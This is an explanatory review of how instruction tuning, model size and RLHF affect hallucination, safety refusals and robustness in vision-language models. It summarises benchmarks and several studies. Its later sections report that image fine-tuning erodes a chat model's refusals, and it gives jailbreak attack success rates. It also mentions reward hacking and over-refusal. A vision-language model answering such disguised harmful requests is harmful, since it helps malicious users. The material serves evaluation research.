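# How instruction tuning, model size and human feedback affect the trustworthiness of vision-language models

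## How vision-language models are trained and how their trustworthiness is measured

A vision-language model is a language model that takes both images and text as input. It can, for example, answer a question about a photograph. Developers usually start with a trained text-only language model, add a component that converts images into vectors, and train the combination on images paired with text. Researchers built the first widely copied open models of this kind in 2023, and most general-purpose AI assistants now accept images.

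Vision-language models can fail in ways that text-only models cannot. They describe objects that are not in the picture. An image can lead some of them to answer a harmful request, and a small, deliberately computed change to the pixels can make them misread a scene. Three choices by developers could plausibly reduce or worsen these faults: the example answers used for instruction tuning, the number of parameters, and the use of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The effects of these choices are hard to separate, partly because of how developers build the models and partly because of how researchers score them.

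### The parts and the order of training

LLaVA, the model from *Visual Instruction Tuning* by Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), is simple enough to serve as the example. It has a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into a grid of vectors; LLaVA uses CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match images with captions. It has a backbone, the text-only language model, in this case a chat model named Vicuna. Between them sits a connector, which translates the encoder's vectors into the format of the backbone's word vectors:

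$$h = W\,g(v)$$

Here $v$ is the image, $g$ the vision encoder, $W$ a trainable matrix and $h$ the resulting sequence of vectors. Each vector in $h$ has the same length as the vectors the backbone uses for words, so the backbone can process $h$ like extra text in the prompt.

Liu and colleagues trained the model in two stages. In the first, connector alignment, they froze the encoder and the backbone and trained only $W$ on 595,000 captioned images. In the second, visual instruction tuning, they kept the encoder frozen and trained $W$ and the backbone together on 158,000 examples of instructions about images, paired with answers. Visual instruction tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers token by token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Because this stage changes the backbone's weights, it can also change how the model handles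 text without an image.

A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the example answers. Liu and colleagues gave it captions and the coordinates of labelled objects instead of the images, and it used these to write conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning questions. The method is cheap, but *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) points out that it occasionally produces examples that do not match the image, and that automatic filters cannot easily remove them. LLaVA-1.5, the successor described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), uses a two-layer network as its connector and takes higher-resolution images. It was trained on 665,000 instruction examples that combine the GPT-4 data with academic question-answering datasets.

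Preference training is an optional last stage. Neither LLaVA nor LLaVA-1.5 went through it. Sun and colleagues added it to LLaVA. They had crowdworkers compare 10,000 pairs of answers, at a cost of about $3,000, and pick the answer in each pair with fewer hallucinations, meaning statements about the image that the image does not support. If the two answers tied, the crowdworkers picked the more helpful one.

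Training has gained stages since 2023 but kept the same basic structure. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same three parts and an opening stage that trains only the connector, on about 67 billion tokens. The team then trains the whole model on roughly two trillion more tokens, so the vision encoder no longer stays frozen as it did in the older papers. After that, the team applies SFT on long worked reasoning, distillation (training on the outputs of stronger models) and reinforcement learning. "Reinforcement learning" no longer implies human preferences, because developers can reward answers by checking them against a known solution, a method known as RL with verifiable rewards.

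### The training objectives

Write $q$ for the prompt, including any earlier turns of the conversation, $y$ for the answer, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid v, q)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to that answer. SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid v, q, y_{<i})$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens in the example answer, $y_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to each token of the example. A non-existent object and a comma weigh the same, and training never presents an answer as a bad one. Sun and colleagues see a cause of hallucination in this. Whoever wrote the example does not know what the model can make out in the image, so the model learns to speculate about details it cannot see. The LLaVA-1.5 work offers some support: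 raising the input resolution to 448 pixels a side significantly reduced hallucination, and Liu and colleagues suggest that a model learns to hallucinate when too much of its training data describes detail beyond its resolution.

RLHF needs preference data: for each image and prompt, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. Developers first fit a reward model $r_\phi$, typically a copy of the SFT model that outputs one score in place of text, by minimising

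$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(v,q,y^+,y^-)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(v,q,y^+) - r_\phi(v,q,y^-)\big)\right]$$

The symbol $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters, $D$ for the preference data and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over it. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so that $\sigma$ of the difference in scores is the predicted chance that a person prefers $y^+$. The vision-language model then trains to raise its score:

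$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(v,q)\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r_\phi(v,q,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(y\mid v,q)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid v,q)\right]$$

In this step, the images and prompts come from a dataset, and the model writes the answers $y$ itself. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the end of SFT. The KL divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the model's own answers, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the reference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for this penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and without a penalty the model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers. The penalty does not fully prevent reward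 hacking, in which the reward score rises but human ratings of the answers do not.

Rafailov and colleagues also showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their derivation is for text, but adding the image $v$ as one more condition changes nothing in it. The best possible solution to the RLHF objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid v,q) = \frac{1}{Z(v,q)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid v,q)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(v,q,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

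where $Z$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. Substitute this into the reward-model loss, and the $Z$ term cancels, because it depends only on the image and the prompt and is therefore the same for both answers. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(v,q,y^+,y^-)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid v,q)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid v,q)}\right)\right]$$

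Suppose a photograph shows a plate on a table. The preferred answer mentions the plate, and the rejected answer adds a fork that is not there. The SFT model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −12 and the rejected one −10, so the rejected answer is about seven times as likely. Before the first update, the trained model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.69$. Some updates later, the log-probabilities are −11 and −14, which makes the preferred answer about twenty times as likely as the rejected one. The log-ratios are now +1 and −4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the quantity inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (1+4) = 0.5$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.5) = 0.47$. The pair also has less influence on the parameters than before, because DPO's gradient weights each pair by how wrongly the model still orders it, and that weight has dropped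 from 0.50 to 0.38.

If the log-probabilities had ended at −13 and −16, the loss would be the same, because DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities. But the model would give the correct answer less probability than it had at the start. When both answers lose probability, other answers gain it, and these may be better or just vaguer.

### Truthfulness scores

The definitions in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) suit all the comparisons that follow. Truthfulness is the degree to which a model's answers are free of errors, whether caused by its own limits or by misleading input. Safety means that its answers do no harm, which rules out toxic output and help with malicious requests. Robustness is how well the model maintains its performance when inputs are unusual, corrupted or deliberately altered.

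The most common truthfulness test for these models is POPE, introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023). The model answers six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" about each of 500 photographs. The correct answer is yes for three of them and no for the other three. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways: at random, from the objects most frequent in the whole dataset ("popular"), or from those that most often appear alongside what is in the picture ("adversarial"). The main metric is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's yes answers that are right) and recall (the share of questions whose correct answer is yes that the model gets right).

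F1 treats yes and no answers unequally. One early model in the study by Li and colleagues answered yes to practically everything, which gave it 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 66.7. A model that always answered no would have the same accuracy but an F1 of zero. The original LLaVA said yes at least 95% of the time and scored between 67 and 69, so for practical purposes the scale starts in the high sixties. LLaVA's instruction data contained few yes/no questions, and Sun and colleagues raised its POPE score by six points just by adding a dataset that has many. Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the format and have little to do with how well the model recognizes what is in an image.

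Label errors are a further problem. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck every image and found errors in 9.3% of the yes questions and 1.7% of the no questions. Another 13.8% and 4.3%, respectively, were too ambiguous to grade. This imbalance lowers the scores of cautious models, which answer no more often. By the old labels, InternVL2.5-78B wrongly answered no to 254 of the 1,500 yes questions. The corrected labels reduced this to about 78 and moved the model from below the 8B version to well above it. Many models now also score above 90% on both kinds of question, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

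Yes/no questions do not capture what a model mentions unprompted in a long description. An older metric, CHAIR, measures the share of objects named in a caption that are not in the image. The score depends heavily on the wording of the request. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption", the captions grew longer and the share of hallucinated objects rose from 10.5% to 18.8%.

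Sun and colleagues' MMHal-Bench has 96 open questions about images, on topics such as counting, spatial relations and objects that are not there. GPT-4 rates each answer without seeing the picture, by comparing it with a human-written answer and a list of what the image contains. On two models, its judgments about hallucination matched human judgments 94% of the time. But the test is small, and it includes only questions on which one particular LLaVA model hallucinated, which puts that model at a disadvantage. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well, and one of their examples shows that evasion can look much like honesty. Asked for the gender of the person riding a motorcycle that has no rider, their RLHF-trained model replied that the image did not provide enough information and warned against assumptions based on visual cues. This answer avoids the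 earlier models' mistake of inventing a man or woman, but it never plainly states that nobody is on the motorcycle.

### Safety and robustness scores

Safety tests usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, or a refusal rate, the share that the model declines. The harmful part may be in the text, in the picture, or only in the combination of the two. Searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" is a simple way to judge answers, but a model can apologise and then comply, or write something useless without apologising. Using a second language model as the judge catches more of these cases but introduces other errors.

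A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. So does a model too weak to read the request or write working instructions, which matters when comparing a small model with a large one. The remedy is to also measure over-refusal, which is how often the same model refuses harmless requests. Suppose one model refuses 98 of 100 harmful requests and 40 of 100 harmless ones, while another refuses 92 of the harmful requests and 2 of the harmless ones. The first has the lower attack success rate, but most users would prefer the second. Such trade-offs are common in practice. Zhang and colleagues found that safety training on examples of refusal often made models less helpful.

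To test robustness, researchers corrupt images with noise, blur or unusual styles, or compute adversarial images, in which small changes to the pixels push the model toward an error. They then measure accuracy again. The ranking of models can depend on whether researchers report the remaining accuracy or the drop. A model that falls from 80% to 60% loses more than one that falls from 50% to 42%, but it still answers more questions correctly. Measured by the drop alone, a model that says yes to every POPE question is perfectly robust, because corruption never changes its answers. Attackers compute adversarial images against a particular network, often the vision encoder. A model with a different encoder may withstand these images only because they were not designed for it, so a fair test attacks each model separately and with equal effort.

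### What "size" means, and what a fair comparison needs

The size in a model's name is usually its total number of parameters. Most of these belong to the backbone, though the vision encoder has its own count. In mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only part of the network, so total and active parameters differ. The largest Qwen3-VL has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active for any one token. Which of two models is larger can therefore depend on which count is used. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) tested open model families on standard benchmarks, including a jigsaw task on which Qwen3-VL-4B scored 84% and the mixture-of-experts 30B version scored 60%. The 30B version has 3 billion active parameters, so the 4B model is larger by active count. Active size doesn't fully explain the result, because the 32B version, in which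 every parameter is active, also scored 22 points below the 4B.

Even within one model family, several components tend to change together. The table lists the components of InternVL2.5, as given in *Expanding Performance Boundaries of Open-Source Multimodal Models* (2024), alongside the POPE scores that Neuhaus and Hein measured.

| Model | Vision encoder | Backbone | POPE F1, original labels | POPE F1, corrected labels |
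|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | InternViT, 0.3B | InternLM2.5, 7B | 89.7 | 91.1 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | InternViT, 6B | InternLM2.5, 20B | 90.1 | 91.3 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | InternViT, 6B | Qwen2.5, 32B | 86.9 | 92.1 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | InternViT, 6B | Qwen2.5, 72B | 88.7 | 94.1 |

The score rises with each increase in model size when the corrected labels are used, although with the original labels extra size seems useless or slightly harmful. The language model's size may not explain the whole rise, because other components change too. The encoder grows twentyfold from 8B to 26B, and the backbone comes from a different developer from 26B to 38B. Only the last step, which adds two points, keeps the encoder and the backbone family fixed.

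The encoder and the backbone's origin are confounds here, because they changed together with the factor under study and could explain the result. The encoder could well be the explanation. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), POPE scores with a single backbone ranged from about 85 to 92 depending on the encoder's version and resolution, a wider range than across the entire InternVL2.5 family. Saxena and colleagues list other things that may differ between model sizes within a family, including the training data, the alignment procedure and how the model processes images at test time.

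A one-factor comparison therefore needs two models with the same encoder, backbone family, data and training stages, apart from the factor being tested. Both models must also be tested on the same prompts. Repeated training runs would show how much of a difference is due to chance. Released checkpoints rarely come in such pairs because developers adjust the training recipe at each size to get the best model they can. Human feedback can also enter unnoticed through the backbone. Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat had already been through RLHF before it was given a vision encoder, whereas Vicuna had only had SFT, so vision-language models built on these two backbones differ in their exposure to human feedback even if their image training is identical.

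Comparing finished models reveals little about which training choices caused their differences. InstructBLIP, released in 2023, did better than LLaVA on short factual questions and worse in conversation, but the two models differed in connector, amount of image-text training (129 million pairs for InstructBLIP and 595,000 for LLaVA), instruction data, and whether the backbone was trained. To separate such effects, Liu and colleagues changed LLaVA one step at a time. Adding a sentence to the training prompts that asked for a single word or phrase raised the score on MME, a yes/no perception test, by 127 points. Moving from a 7B to a 13B backbone, the last step on the way to LLaVA-1.5, raised it by 21 points.

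That last step, from 7B to 13B, nearly isolates the effect of size, because the encoder, resolution and data stayed the same. The score on MM-Vet, a test of open-ended visual conversation, rose from 31.1 to 36.1. POPE scores hardly changed. The 7B model scored 87.3, 86.1 and 84.2 on the random, popular and adversarial questions, and the 13B model scored 87.1, 86.2 and 84.5. Liu and colleagues report only one score for each size, so we can't tell how much these numbers would vary if the same model were trained twice.

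## Six language models given the same image instructions: effects on text truthfulness and ethics

*Sight Beyond Text* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested how visual instruction tuning changes six language models' answers to text-only questions. Two versions of LLaMA-2 7B, trained separately on 80,000 of LLaVA's image instructions, outscored Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, one on truthfulness and the other on ethics, even though Meta had used over a million human annotations to train the chat model. The paper describes these gains as unexpected, but its full results are much less favourable, and one of the other language models lost almost a quarter of its truthfulness score.

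### The models and the tests

Three of the language models, OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, had been trained only to predict text. The other three were instruction-tuned versions of these. OpenAlpaca-3B was tuned on a small instruction dataset, Vicuna-7B on 125,000 conversations that users had shared online, and LLaMA-2-Chat-7B on instruction data and then with RLHF. Tu and colleagues gave all six the LLaVA architecture and trained them in LLaVA's two stages, using the 80,000 instructions in the second. They also ran image tests, including captioning of corrupted pictures, but they measured truthfulness and ethics on the language model alone, after removing the vision encoder and the connector.

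The Ethics benchmark tests knowledge of basic moral concepts. Most of its items have two possible labels, so a model that guesses should score somewhere near 50%. The truthfulness test comes from Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, who wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One asks what happens if you smash a mirror, and a model that has learned web text well may answer that you will have seven years of bad luck. Each question comes with a set $T$ of true reference answers and a set $F$ of false ones. The mc2 score for a question $q$ is the share of probability that the model gives to the true answers:

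$$\text{mc2}(q) = \frac{\sum_{a \in T} p(a \mid q)}{\sum_{a \in T} p(a \mid q) + \sum_{a \in F} p(a \mid q)}$$

If the true answers have a total probability of 0.002 and the false ones 0.003, the score is 0.4. Under the stricter mc1 score, a question counts as correct only if one designated true answer is more probable than every false one. In a third version, the model writes its own answer, which Tu and colleagues graded by word overlap with the reference answers.

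The table gives each backbone's scores in percent before image training, after full fine-tuning (which updates every weight) and after LoRA, a lighter method. Tu and colleagues report no LoRA results for LLaMA or Vicuna.

| Backbone | Ethics: before / full / LoRA | TruthfulQA mc2: before / full / LoRA | TruthfulQA, written answers: before / full / LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 45.6 / 58.1 / 45.7 | 34.6 / 32.9 / 35.6 | 25.3 / 26.4 / 25.2 |
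| OpenAlpaca-3B | 44.0 / 46.8 / 44.0 | 34.2 / 34.2 / 38.0 | 28.6 / 28.2 / 28.6 |
| LLaMA-7B | 50.4 / 59.1 / – | 34.1 / 35.8 / – | 27.5 / 29.4 / – |
| Vicuna-7B | 66.6 / 60.4 / – | 47.0 / 35.8 / – | 45.4 / 29.3 / – |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 45.8 / 65.4 / 46.1 | 38.9 / 40.2 / 46.0 | 32.3 / 31.5 / 37.9 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-7B | 58.5 / 65.2 / 58.6 | 44.6 / 41.0 / 44.6 | 43.3 / 35.5 / 44.6 |

Neither full fine-tuning nor LoRA made LLaMA-2 better than LLaMA-2-Chat on both truthfulness and ethics. Full fine-tuning raised LLaMA-2's Ethics score by 19.6 points but its mc2 truthfulness score by only 1.3, leaving it 4.4 points below the chat model on mc2. LoRA raised mc2 by 7.1 points but hardly changed the Ethics score, which stayed 12 points below the chat model's. The LoRA version leads the chat model in truthfulness by only 1.4 points on mc2 and 2.6 on mc1. The mc1 lead amounts to about 21 of the 817 questions,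 and each mc1 score has a sampling error of roughly 1.6 points. When the models write their own answers, the chat model is ahead by 5.4 points.

### Why LoRA changes less

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction to it, built from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \gamma AB$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $A$ is $d$ by $r$ and $B$ is $r$ by $k$. The rank $r$ is far smaller than $d$ and $k$, and $\gamma$ is a fixed scaling factor. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. $B$ normally starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. The correction can never have a rank above $r$, whereas full fine-tuning has no such limit. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that the changes full fine-tuning made to Llama-2-7B had 10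 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA correction.

After instruction tuning on code, a LoRA model of rank 64 retained more commonsense and science ability than the fully fine-tuned model, averaging 0.509 on three tests compared with 0.414. But it learned less about coding, solving 42% of the coding problems at a point in training when a rank-256 LoRA model had already matched full fine-tuning's best of 50%. When trained on mathematics data, LoRA with a rank of 256 forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning.

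In Tu and colleagues' results, full fine-tuning also caused more forgetting than LoRA. It lowered LLaMA-2's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 13.7% to 5.5%. On BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage, the score fell from 77.7% to 56.3%. With LoRA, the two scores were 15.0% and 77.6%. Across five such tests and the four backbones trained both ways, LoRA lowered scores by an average of 0.17 points and full fine-tuning by 6.7.

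LoRA improved LLaMA-2's truthfulness more than full fine-tuning did, possibly because it preserved more of the model's knowledge. A model needs some knowledge to recognize a misconception, and full fine-tuning reduced LLaMA-2's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, by 6.5 points, while LoRA left it intact. Tu and colleagues did not test this explanation. LoRA's failure to change Ethics scores on any of the four backbones could also be due to the training settings, since *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning is.

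However, the LoRA version of LLaMA-2 did worse with images than the fully fine-tuned version. On POPE it scored between 50 and 51 in all three settings, which is chance level, while the fully fine-tuned version scored 55 to 65. The gap was smaller in captioning, where the LoRA version reached about 80% of the fully fine-tuned version's score on two standard photo datasets.

### The starting point decides the direction

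Vicuna is LLaMA-7B with extra training on conversations, which had raised its mc2 score 12.9 points above LLaMA's. After full fine-tuning on the image instructions, both models scored 35.8% on mc2. Their scores for written answers were within 0.1 points of each other, and their Ethics scores were within 1.3. LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-2-Chat also ended up close, at 40.2% and 41.0% on mc2 and 65.4% and 65.2% on Ethics.

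Tu and colleagues conclude that visual instruction tuning does little for models that have already had instruction tuning. The near-identical end points suggest, more specifically, that full fine-tuning on these 80,000 examples pulls a model toward a level that depends on the data and the underlying pretrained model, raising backbones that start below that level and lowering those that start above it. This would also explain why LLaMA-2-Chat lost truthfulness but gained 6.7 points on Ethics, where it had started well below 65%. OpenAlpaca's earlier instruction tuning had not raised its mc2 score above OpenLLaMA's, so it had no gain to lose and stayed at 34.2%.

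The pattern has exceptions. The two 3B models finished 11 points apart on Ethics, and LLaMA-2-Chat kept a four-point lead over LLaMA-2 in written answers. Each model was trained only once, so chance could account for some of the smaller differences. Fine-tuned Vicuna still answered 44.0% of MMLU correctly, against 27.7% for fine-tuned LLaMA, so Vicuna kept most of its knowledge while losing its advantage in truthfulness. Image training can also weaken the refusals of harmful requests that aligned backbones have learned.

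### How much the images contribute

To test whether the images mattered, Tu and colleagues trained models on the same instructions and answers without the pictures. Most of the benefit remained. Adding the images back raised scores by about 2.5 points on average across three model variants and three tests. They note that the gain from images was consistent, and argue that the quality of the text still depends on the pictures it describes. But GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's example answers without seeing the pictures, so training on the text alone is ordinary instruction tuning on a stronger model's output.

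Instruction text unrelated to images can raise these scores more than image instructions do. Vicuna's conversations raised LLaMA's scores by 12.9 points on mc2 and 16.2 on Ethics, compared with 1.7 and 8.7 for the image instructions. The choice of text matters a good deal, though, since OpenAlpaca's instruction data left both scores slightly below OpenLLaMA's. *MLAN* (2024) compared mostly text-based with image-based instruction tuning, with the number of examples fixed at 186,000, and also found that text-based tuning gave strong results on both language and vision tests with far less image data.

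Tu and colleagues also compared the three kinds of LLaVA data, using 20,000 examples of each, and found that the kind that most improved alignment depended on the benchmark. Conversations helped most on Ethics, by about 15 points for LLaMA-2 and 3 for LLaMA-2-Chat. Detailed descriptions and reasoning questions did more for TruthfulQA, with gains of over 2 and 6 points on the same two models. LLaMA-2's initial 45.8% on Ethics is about what guessing would give, and conversations contain many short questions with direct answers, so some of its gain may come from learning to answer such questions at all.

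### What multiple-choice TruthfulQA measures

A higher mc2 score means that a model assigns more probability to the true reference answers relative to the false ones, but the model may still not write a true answer itself. After full fine-tuning, LLaMA-2's mc2 score rose by 1.3 points while its score for written answers fell by 0.9. In the written version, Lin and colleagues count "No comment" as truthful, so a model that always gave that answer would be perfectly truthful under their definition. They therefore also grade how informative an answer is.

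Style can affect the multiple-choice scores as well. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a simple classifier that uses only six surface features of an answer, such as its length, its hedging and whether it opens with a negation. Without the question, it correctly labels 68.9% of the answers as true or false, where chance is 50%. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. Training on GPT-4's careful prose might make hedged, longer answers more probable and so raise mc2 without making the model any better informed. Nobody has checked whether this happened to LLaMA-2. The benchmark still has value despite the bias, since 14 open models ranked in nearly the same order on a cleaned set of 476 question pairs as on the full set.

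Another flaw, which has drawn more attention, is that a model shown all the options at once can sometimes identify the true one because it differs from the rest. The original scoring avoids this by computing the probability of each answer separately. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025), a post by the benchmark's creators, introduces a two-option version and finds little sign that models had exploited the flaw. The post also notes that pretrained models score well below chat models of similar general ability, which is a reason to expect almost any decent instruction tuning to raise LLaMA-2's score, with or without images.

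### Evidence from newer models

Later work has looked more at lost skills than at TruthfulQA. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation*, took the language models out of six recent vision-language models, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, and compared each with a text-only chat model from the same family. Knowledge was better preserved than in 2023, with MMLU scores changing by −2.3 to +3.0 points. Scores fell more on tasks with strict rules about the form of the answer. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions such as a word limit, all six scored lower, by 1.8 to 18.7 points.

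The choice of language model mattered here too. The two models related to Qwen3-8B lost 1.8 and 5.4 points, and the two related to Qwen2.5-7B lost 8.9 and 9.6. Choi, Kim and Kim connect this to the "attention sink", an early position in the text that receives a large share of a language model's attention. Language models with a stronger sink before image training lost less, with a rank correlation of 0.97 over the six pairs and 0.88 over a wider set of 17. They acknowledge that the language models also differ in developer, training recipe and pretraining data.

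Images appear to play a larger role in one of their comparisons than in Tu and colleagues' ablation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, which had further training on text only, matched the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on IFEval and beat it by 5.5 points on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored below the ordinary model by 9.6 points on IFEval and 14.3 on GSM8K. These released models differ in much more than whether they were trained on images, whereas Tu and colleagues kept the text fixed. The two results are compatible if the instruction text produces most of the gain in truthfulness and training on images adds to the loss of other skills.

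Image training can also make a model more confident in its wrong answers. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA-1.5-7B and its backbone, Vicuna-1.5-7B, the same text-only exam questions. Accuracy fell from 53.9% for Vicuna to 39.8% for LLaVA, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.20 to 0.42. They saw similar overconfidence in a Qwen-based model family.

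Some of what the backbone learned about truthfulness may survive fine-tuning. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on each attention head, one of the parallel units in a layer, to tell true answers from hallucinated ones given a context. The heads that carried this information in Vicuna and Qwen2.5 largely still carried it in the vision-language models built on them, with correlations of about 0.77 to 0.98. Between Vicuna and the unrelated Mistral-7B, the correlation was close to zero. The classifiers tested faithfulness to a given text or image, not popular misconceptions, so they can't establish what happened to Vicuna on TruthfulQA. But they make it plausible that fine-tuning changed which answers Vicuna gives without erasing the information it needs to tell true from false. In *LinguDistill*, Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues (2026)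 found that lost language skills can be recovered by using the original backbone as a teacher for the vision-language model built from it.

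## How learning to process images weakens a chat model's refusals

Most open vision-language models start from a chat model that already refuses harmful requests, but the image instructions it is then trained on contain almost no refusals. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, measured the effect on LLaMA-2-Chat 7B, which Meta had trained for safety with RLHF. They removed harmful examples from LLaVA's data and trained the model on the rest. Its attack success rate on text requests rose from 10.4% to 54.4%, and on requests with images it reached 96.2%. Its refusal rate also fell from 68.0% to 19.6% on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process.

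### The filter, the judge and the tests

Lee and colleagues used LLaMA-Guard 3 8B, a language model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe, to check every question and answer in the training data. They used a separate classifier to detect explicit images. They removed any example that either classifier flagged, then followed LLaVA-1.5's two training stages with the CLIP encoder frozen throughout.

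LLaMA-Guard also classified each request together with the model's answer, and an attack counted as successful if the answer fell into any of 14 categories of harm. Using the same classifier for both jobs is useful because, if it misses some kind of harm in the training data, it will probably miss the same kind in the answers. Leftover examples of that kind are therefore unlikely to explain a rise in the score.

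LLaMA-Guard reads only text, so it judged answers about pictures without seeing them. One of the three image tests, SIUO, pairs a harmless question with a harmless image, and the two are dangerous only in combination, which is hard to recognize from the text alone. On the other two image tests, MM-SafetyBench and FigStep, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025) found in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* that a LLaMA-Guard judge gave lower attack success rates than a search for refusal phrases, because it did not classify some sensitive topics as harmful. Their phrase search gave LLaVA-1.5-7B an attack success rate of 96.4% on MM-SafetyBench, about the same as Lee and colleagues' LLaMA-Guard figures. The 96.2% is therefore better evidence that the model almost never refused than that nearly all its answers were dangerous.

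### What the model lost and what it kept

Lee and colleagues tested the model every 400 training steps and found that the attack success rate on text rose during training. Most of the successful attacks behind the final 54.4% came from WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests disguised by jailbreaking tactics. The rate on that set rose from 10.9% to 58.1%. On SorryBench, which consists mainly of plainly worded requests, it rose from 6.5% to 26.2%. There is no image figure from before training because LLaMA-2-Chat cannot process images.

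The model's other abilities changed little after image training. Its average score across seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages stayed at 51.4%. Its score on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, fell only from 17.8% to 16.3%, a much smaller loss than Tu and colleagues saw after fully fine-tuning LLaMA-2. Refusals can evidently weaken a great deal while general scores stay the same, so a developer who checks only general benchmarks would miss the change.

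### Other models show the same direction

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) compares LLaVA-1.5 with its backbone, Vicuna-1.5, on identical text prompts. The prompts included no images, so any difference must come from the changed weights. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase. The table gives their results in percent, including those for LLaVA models they retrained on cleaned data.

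| Model | Plain harmful requests | Harmful requests with a simple jailbreak | Harmful XSTest questions | Harmless XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 3.3 | 69.4 | 9.5 | 74.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.5 | 78.3 | 26.5 | 91.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, cleaned data | 5.8 | 73.3 | 22.5 | 83.1 |
| Vicuna-1.5-13B | 0.4 | 49.8 | 5.5 | 75.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.1 | 74.2 | 10.0 | 85.2 |
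| LLaVA-1.5-13B, cleaned data | 1.7 | 63.5 | 6.5 | 83.2 |

At both sizes, LLaVA complies more often than Vicuna with every kind of request, harmful or harmless. The increase on plain harmful requests is small, because LLaVA still refuses nearly all of them. Lee and colleagues report a far larger change for the 7B pair, from 11.6% to 58.7% on their text tests.

The two groups also disagree about over-refusal. Lee and colleagues found that Vicuna refused 27.3% of XSTest's harmless questions and LLaVA 25.3%, whereas Zong and colleagues' figures imply a fall from 26.0% to 8.8%. For LLaMA-2-Chat, the two groups' refusal rates are 68.0% and 31.6%. Different system prompts or ways of detecting refusals could explain these gaps, and the evidence that safety declines is stronger than the evidence for how much it declines.

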